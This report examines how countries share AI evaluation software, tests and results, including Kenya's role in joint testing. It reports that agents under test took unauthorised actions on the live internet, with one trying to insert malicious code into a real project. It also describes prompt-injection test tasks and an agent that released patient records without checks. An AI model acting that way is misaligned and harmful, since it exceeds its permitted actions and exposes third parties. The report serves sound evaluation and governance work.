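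Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back small safety improvements until they add up to a large one. They say this is not a general argument against sharing. If states are very hostile to one another, they may already be deploying their most powerful systems, and making those systems safer simply reduces the risk.

A related model by Trager and others is less alarming. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that competition can cancel the benefit of a safety breakthrough, because companies use the breakthrough to build riskier systems. But overall risk increases only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers an increase highly unlikely in practice. Companies that already push performance as far as they can have little room to take more risk, so they gain the most from safety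 research. Both models are theoretical, and neither measures risk compensation among real AI developers.

The argument is also weaker for tests than for safety methods. A test measures how dangerous a model is but doesn't make it safer, and a bad result is a reason to wait. The main danger is a falsely reassuring result, so poor elicitation is a bigger concern for a new institute than risk compensation.

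Sharing results between competitors is less straightforward. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies how knowing one another's capabilities affects states in a race. A state that learns it is far behind might give up, while one that learns it is close might race harder. Gan also describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to hold back if their capabilities are hidden. In that case, trustworthy test results could help both firms slow down.

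### What the safeguards cost the recipient

Donors can reduce most of these risks, but usually by giving the recipient less.

The simplest safeguard is to release material in stages. An institute could share its software now, its results after a model's launch, and its older test questions once they are no longer sensitive. But if the recipient country gets the results three months after the launch, its banks and hospitals may already be using the model. Old questions are good for training staff, but developers may have trained their models on them by then.

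Blomquist and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary, which could run sensitive tests and share only the conclusions. This would suit a country that wants an answer quickly. But the country's own staff wouldn't learn to run the tests, and they would have trouble telling whether the intermediary had tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities.

Another option is to let other countries use the questions without seeing them. Bucknall and colleagues cite early work on secure enclaves, protected computing environments that can keep test data private during an evaluation. This keeps dangerous content secret and the questions out of training data. However, a recipient that sees only a score can't check whether the questions make sense in its own language or cover the risks it cares about. Letting a few of its experts inspect a sample would help, though it would make the questions less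 secret.

The usual proposal for sharing models and computing power safely is to supervise access. Dennis and colleagues suggest audits, reporting requirements, and checks by cloud providers that nobody is using shared computers to train high-risk models. Controls built into chips might eventually do some of this, but they need much more research. Developers could offer access to models through an API that limits changes and has stricter safeguards than usual. Those safeguards would particularly hinder evaluators, who need to know what the model can do without them. Supervision also lets the donor see what the recipient is testing, which is awkward if the recipient is investigating a company from the donor's country.

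A recipient can avoid some of these drawbacks by writing its own tests. A Kenyan team doesn't need anyone's secrets to test a chatbot for fraud in Kiswahili, and it can keep its best questions private. Foreign institutes may then want access to those questions, which the team could offer in return for methods it lacks.

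## What has been shared, and who uses it?

A country may need years to put a training programme to use after a donor government announces it, so it helps to divide the record into four steps. First, a donor makes a pledge. Second, it releases something that other countries can obtain. Third, someone outside the donor uses it. Fourth, a result from that use changes what a government or company does. Uptake starts at the third step, and there is much less public evidence from that step on.

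### What governments have promised

Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States founded the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. At its first meeting, governments and other funders pledged roughly $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as deepfakes. This research may help institutes recognise fake videos, but their staff won't learn how to test a model from it. There seems to be no public account of what the money achieved.

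After a 2025 meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American institute had already dropped "safety" from its name. Wählisch (2026) notes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the Trump administration also shifted the institute's mission toward national security and American competitiveness.

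The network still had the same ten members in July 2026 (UK AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). India has an institute but is not a member, and Germany decided only in June 2026 to create one.

Kenya, the network's only African member, had already agreed to cooperate with the US on AI safety. The April 2024 agreement between its digital ministry and the US Commerce Department provided for support from bodies such as the American institute, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced US-Kenya cooperation agreement on Artificial Intelligence and Digital Upskilling*. There seems to be no public record of what support followed.

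The larger capacity programmes mostly support the use of AI. In September 2024, the US State Department and eight technology companies announced a partnership worth more than $100 million. It offered access to models and computing power, technical training, and help with local datasets. A recipient could perhaps spend some of the computing credits on evaluation, but safety testing was not among the partnership's main aims.

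China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, calls for helping developing countries govern AI as well as use it, and for systems that test AI according to its level of risk. However, it is a statement of principles and does not promise tests or staff to any particular country.

The commitments of 2026 follow a similar pattern. In July, universities and AI centres from four continents launched a UN-supported Artificial Intelligence Capacity Development Network in Geneva. JKUAT, the Kenyan university that hosts one of the founding centres, lists the network's areas of cooperation as skills, shared computing power, datasets, collections of models, policy and responsible use. The list does not include model testing, though trained people and shared computers could support it.

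Commitments at the Nairobi AI Forum centred on infrastructure, investment and the adoption of AI in fields such as education and agriculture, according to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact*. A partnership between Kenya, India and Italy, which TechArena (2026) reported in February, also seems mainly useful for public services.

A few newer promises concern safety. *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (Capital FM, 2026) reports that Kenya is working on a declaration on AI safety with countries including Australia and Britain, and that Kenya's efforts will focus particularly on protecting children. In September 2026, Kenya also signed a declaration with Anthropic. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) describes it as a framework for cooperation on responsible AI, research and applications.

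Anthropic's agreement with Australia is more specific about testing. Digital Watch's *Australia and Anthropic deepen AI safety cooperation* reports that it provides for Anthropic to share findings about its models' capabilities with the Australian institute and to work with the institute on safety evaluations. Either agreement could lead to real access, but signing an agreement doesn't show that testers have received anything.

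### What anyone can download

The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, in May 2024. Anyone can use it for free. The institute's *Inspect* explains that an evaluation has three parts.

The dataset is usually a table, with a prompt in one column and the correct answer or marking guidance in the other. The solver controls how the model handles each prompt. It might send the prompt once, add an instruction to reason step by step, or give the model tools to use. The scorer then marks the final answer by comparing text or by having another model judge it.

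The institute's example tests whether a model can keep track of what people know. One prompt is a short story in which Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry, followed by a question about where she will look for it. The solver has the model reason, answer and then criticise its own answer. The scorer has a model compare the result with the target, "pantry". To run the same test on another company's model, the user changes the model's name in the command and supplies a key for that company's API.

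A Kenyan team could replace the table with fraud prompts in Kiswahili and keep the rest. It could also start with Inspect Evals, a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made tests. The team would still need to get model access and computing power elsewhere.

Singapore offers a similar tool, Moonshot, which also comes with public tests installed. Its government has published a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The kit may suit many countries better than a frontier evaluation, because a ministry is more likely to be checking a finished chatbot than a new model.

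In June 2026, Britain's institute added an Engineering Playbook, a guide to the equipment and working methods around the tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* divides it into five layers:

- Evaluate covers the testing framework itself;
- Isolate covers ways to run untrusted code without letting it do damage;
- Connect manages and records calls to model providers, and controls their cost;
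- Run provides the machines, data and computing power that researchers work with;
- Scale covers the use of supercomputers to host the largest downloadable models.

The institute suggests that other organisations could use the layers as a plan for "building their own AISI". A small country could adopt the first layer cheaply, but the instructions for using a supercomputer would be of little use if it didn't have one. There is no public record yet of a government building an institute from the Playbook.

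The Playbook also does not guarantee safe testing, so a newcomer that borrows hazardous tests has to learn how to contain them. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at the British institute took unauthorised actions on the live internet, and one tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. Wählisch notes that staff had given the agent internet access and were not actively monitoring it.

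In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science released its first full guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, for third-party evaluators. It covers tests that software or another model can mark. It tells evaluators to define what they want to measure, choose existing tests that fit, and check a sample of the automatic marks against human judgement. It also explains how to draw out a model's best performance.

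It has important gaps for a new institute. It does not explain how to write a test or interpret the results, and it does not cover tests of AI agents or attempts to break safeguards. It also leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test that use less computing power count as good practice, which may be the most urgent of these gaps for a poorly funded team.

### Who uses the software

The best-documented outside users of Inspect are specialist organisations that already knew how to test models. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months, retired its own software and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. The evaluation group METR has also built its own testing platform on Inspect.

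Evidence about governments is less precise. The British institute says other government institutions have adopted Inspect, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national safety institutes use it, but neither source names them. The clearest public evidence comes from the network's three joint tests.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
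|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed agents and two unnamed judges; two more unnamed models for cybersecurity |
| Languages | 14, in one of the tests | 10 | 9, for fraud and data leaks |
| Subjects | School mathematics, reading, multilingual ability | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, jailbreaking, cybersecurity | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, cybersecurity |
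| Shared software | Inspect and Moonshot | Inspect, for cybersecurity | Moonshot, for fraud and data leaks |
| Members that ran models | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Australia, Japan, Britain | Singapore, France, South Korea, Britain, Australia, EU |

The first exercise showed how easily two competent teams can get different results. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's team initially scored a model at 89.9%, while the American team scored the same model at 96.4%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* traces the gap to differences in how the teams limited answer length and extracted the final result. After the teams compared code, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

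Scores on a reading test ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. The American team, which scored highest, had spent more time improving its instructions. Comparing methods with other institutes in this way is useful training for a new team.

For the second exercise, members created 6,000 translated prompts. Human reviewers then found errors in the automatic marking, especially in languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Britain ran the cybersecurity tests on Inspect, and other members used the same software to examine the records. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says the shared format sped up the review.

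The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. A task might give the agent an openly criminal request, or an innocent one that led it to a file containing hidden malicious instructions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. In the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversation, the highest pass rates were about 99%.

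These numbers are weak evidence that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots, though they may well be. The two exercises used different models and tasks, and the third exercise had only 156 tasks per language, each run once. The pass rate also measured skill as well as safety, because an agent failed a harmless task if it couldn't operate the tools. South Korea's team recommended reporting refusals separately.

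The cybersecurity part had a similar problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that faults in the test environment affected 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so some of those failures may have made the models look less capable than they were.

### What Kenya contributed and received

Kenya's team wrote ten of the roughly 80 fraud tasks in the third exercise, along with simulated tools for the agents to use. It translated the test material into Kiswahili, marked the results and wrote the analysis. It also helped examine the records of the cybersecurity tests.

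In Kiswahili, the stronger agent passed 51% of the tasks, slightly above its average across all languages, while the weaker one passed 20%, slightly below its own average. The stronger agent still made serious mistakes. For example, when someone asked for patient records for "research purposes", it handed them over without checking who the person was or whether the patients had agreed.

Kenya's human markers mattered even more than its tasks. The two judge models' judgments differed from theirs on 38% and 42% of the Kiswahili results, compared with averages of about 23% and 28% across all languages.

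In return, Kenya got practice in a joint evaluation, a detailed marking guide with built-in calculators, and results for one of its national languages. Like other countries, it can download Inspect, Moonshot and the guidance. No public record shows that the network gave Kenya money, computing power of its own or access to unreleased models. There is also no public record of Kenya's institute running Inspect or Moonshot by itself, though staff may have done so without publishing anything.

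Eswatini, like Kenya, is looking for a way to do its own testing. In October 2026, it launched a standards centre meant partly to reduce dependence on external assessments, according to Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*. The centre is too new to have much of a record.

### The dispute over British testing

Even a rich and experienced institute can lose access to models. Leading developers have let Britain's institute, founded in 2023, test their models before release, but British law does not require them to.

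In September 2026, Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute its new Mythos 5.1 model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations". The company added that it was working with the US government to widen access quickly. Earlier that year, the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

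On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until US agencies had tested them. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also said that the government made the request "because they're American companies" and that this was existing policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report the next day.

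On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so developers could again share models with Britain before release. A Reuters account in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), described the change as a softer stance on international safety work. The White House did not immediately comment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access was restored after 17 days.

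The security reason has some merit. If a model can find unknown flaws in government software, the United States would want time to fix its own systems before more people get the model. This could justify a short delay for each model. But the argument that the companies are American would justify refusing access for as long as Washington chose.

Britain therefore needs permission from both the developer and, in practice, the US government to test an unreleased American model. The reversal restored only the government's permission, and the developer can still refuse.

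Most countries would be in a weaker position than Britain. A new institute in Nairobi, for example, would have neither Britain's close alliance with the United States nor its institute's funding. Thurnherr's framework reserves unreleased models for close allies at best, and Britain is about as close an ally as the United States has. Britain's institute is the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to Bloomberg, as cited in Stan.

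A country can test models with downloadable weights without either permission, but it won't learn much about an unreleased commercial model that way. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's institute should also do work that depends less on early access, such as supporting British testing firms and researching ways to verify claims about AI systems.

### Whether the results changed any decisions

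No public record shows a government outside the frontier states approving, rejecting or restricting an AI system because of a test it ran with shared tools. This may partly reflect secrecy, since a ministry that drops a chatbot has little reason to publish its test results. But the joint tests were also a poor basis for such decisions. The network warned readers not to use the second exercise to judge whether a system was safe or fit for release. It kept the models in the third exercise anonymous, so a Kenyan hospital could learn that some agents give away patient records too readily, but not which ones to avoid.

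Britain's own testing has had more direct results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the British institute found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests, but it can't force a developer to fix a fault or delay a launch. Wählisch adds that a company can mention government testing in its reports without disclosing what the testers found or how the company responded. He recommends that Germany decide in advance which authority can demand action after a serious finding.

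France's institute gives similar advice to evaluators with little time or money. It says they should know before they start which decision the test will inform, who will make that decision and what result would change it. They can then begin with a quick test and go further only if it finds something. A country with three evaluators could follow this advice without waiting for a donor.
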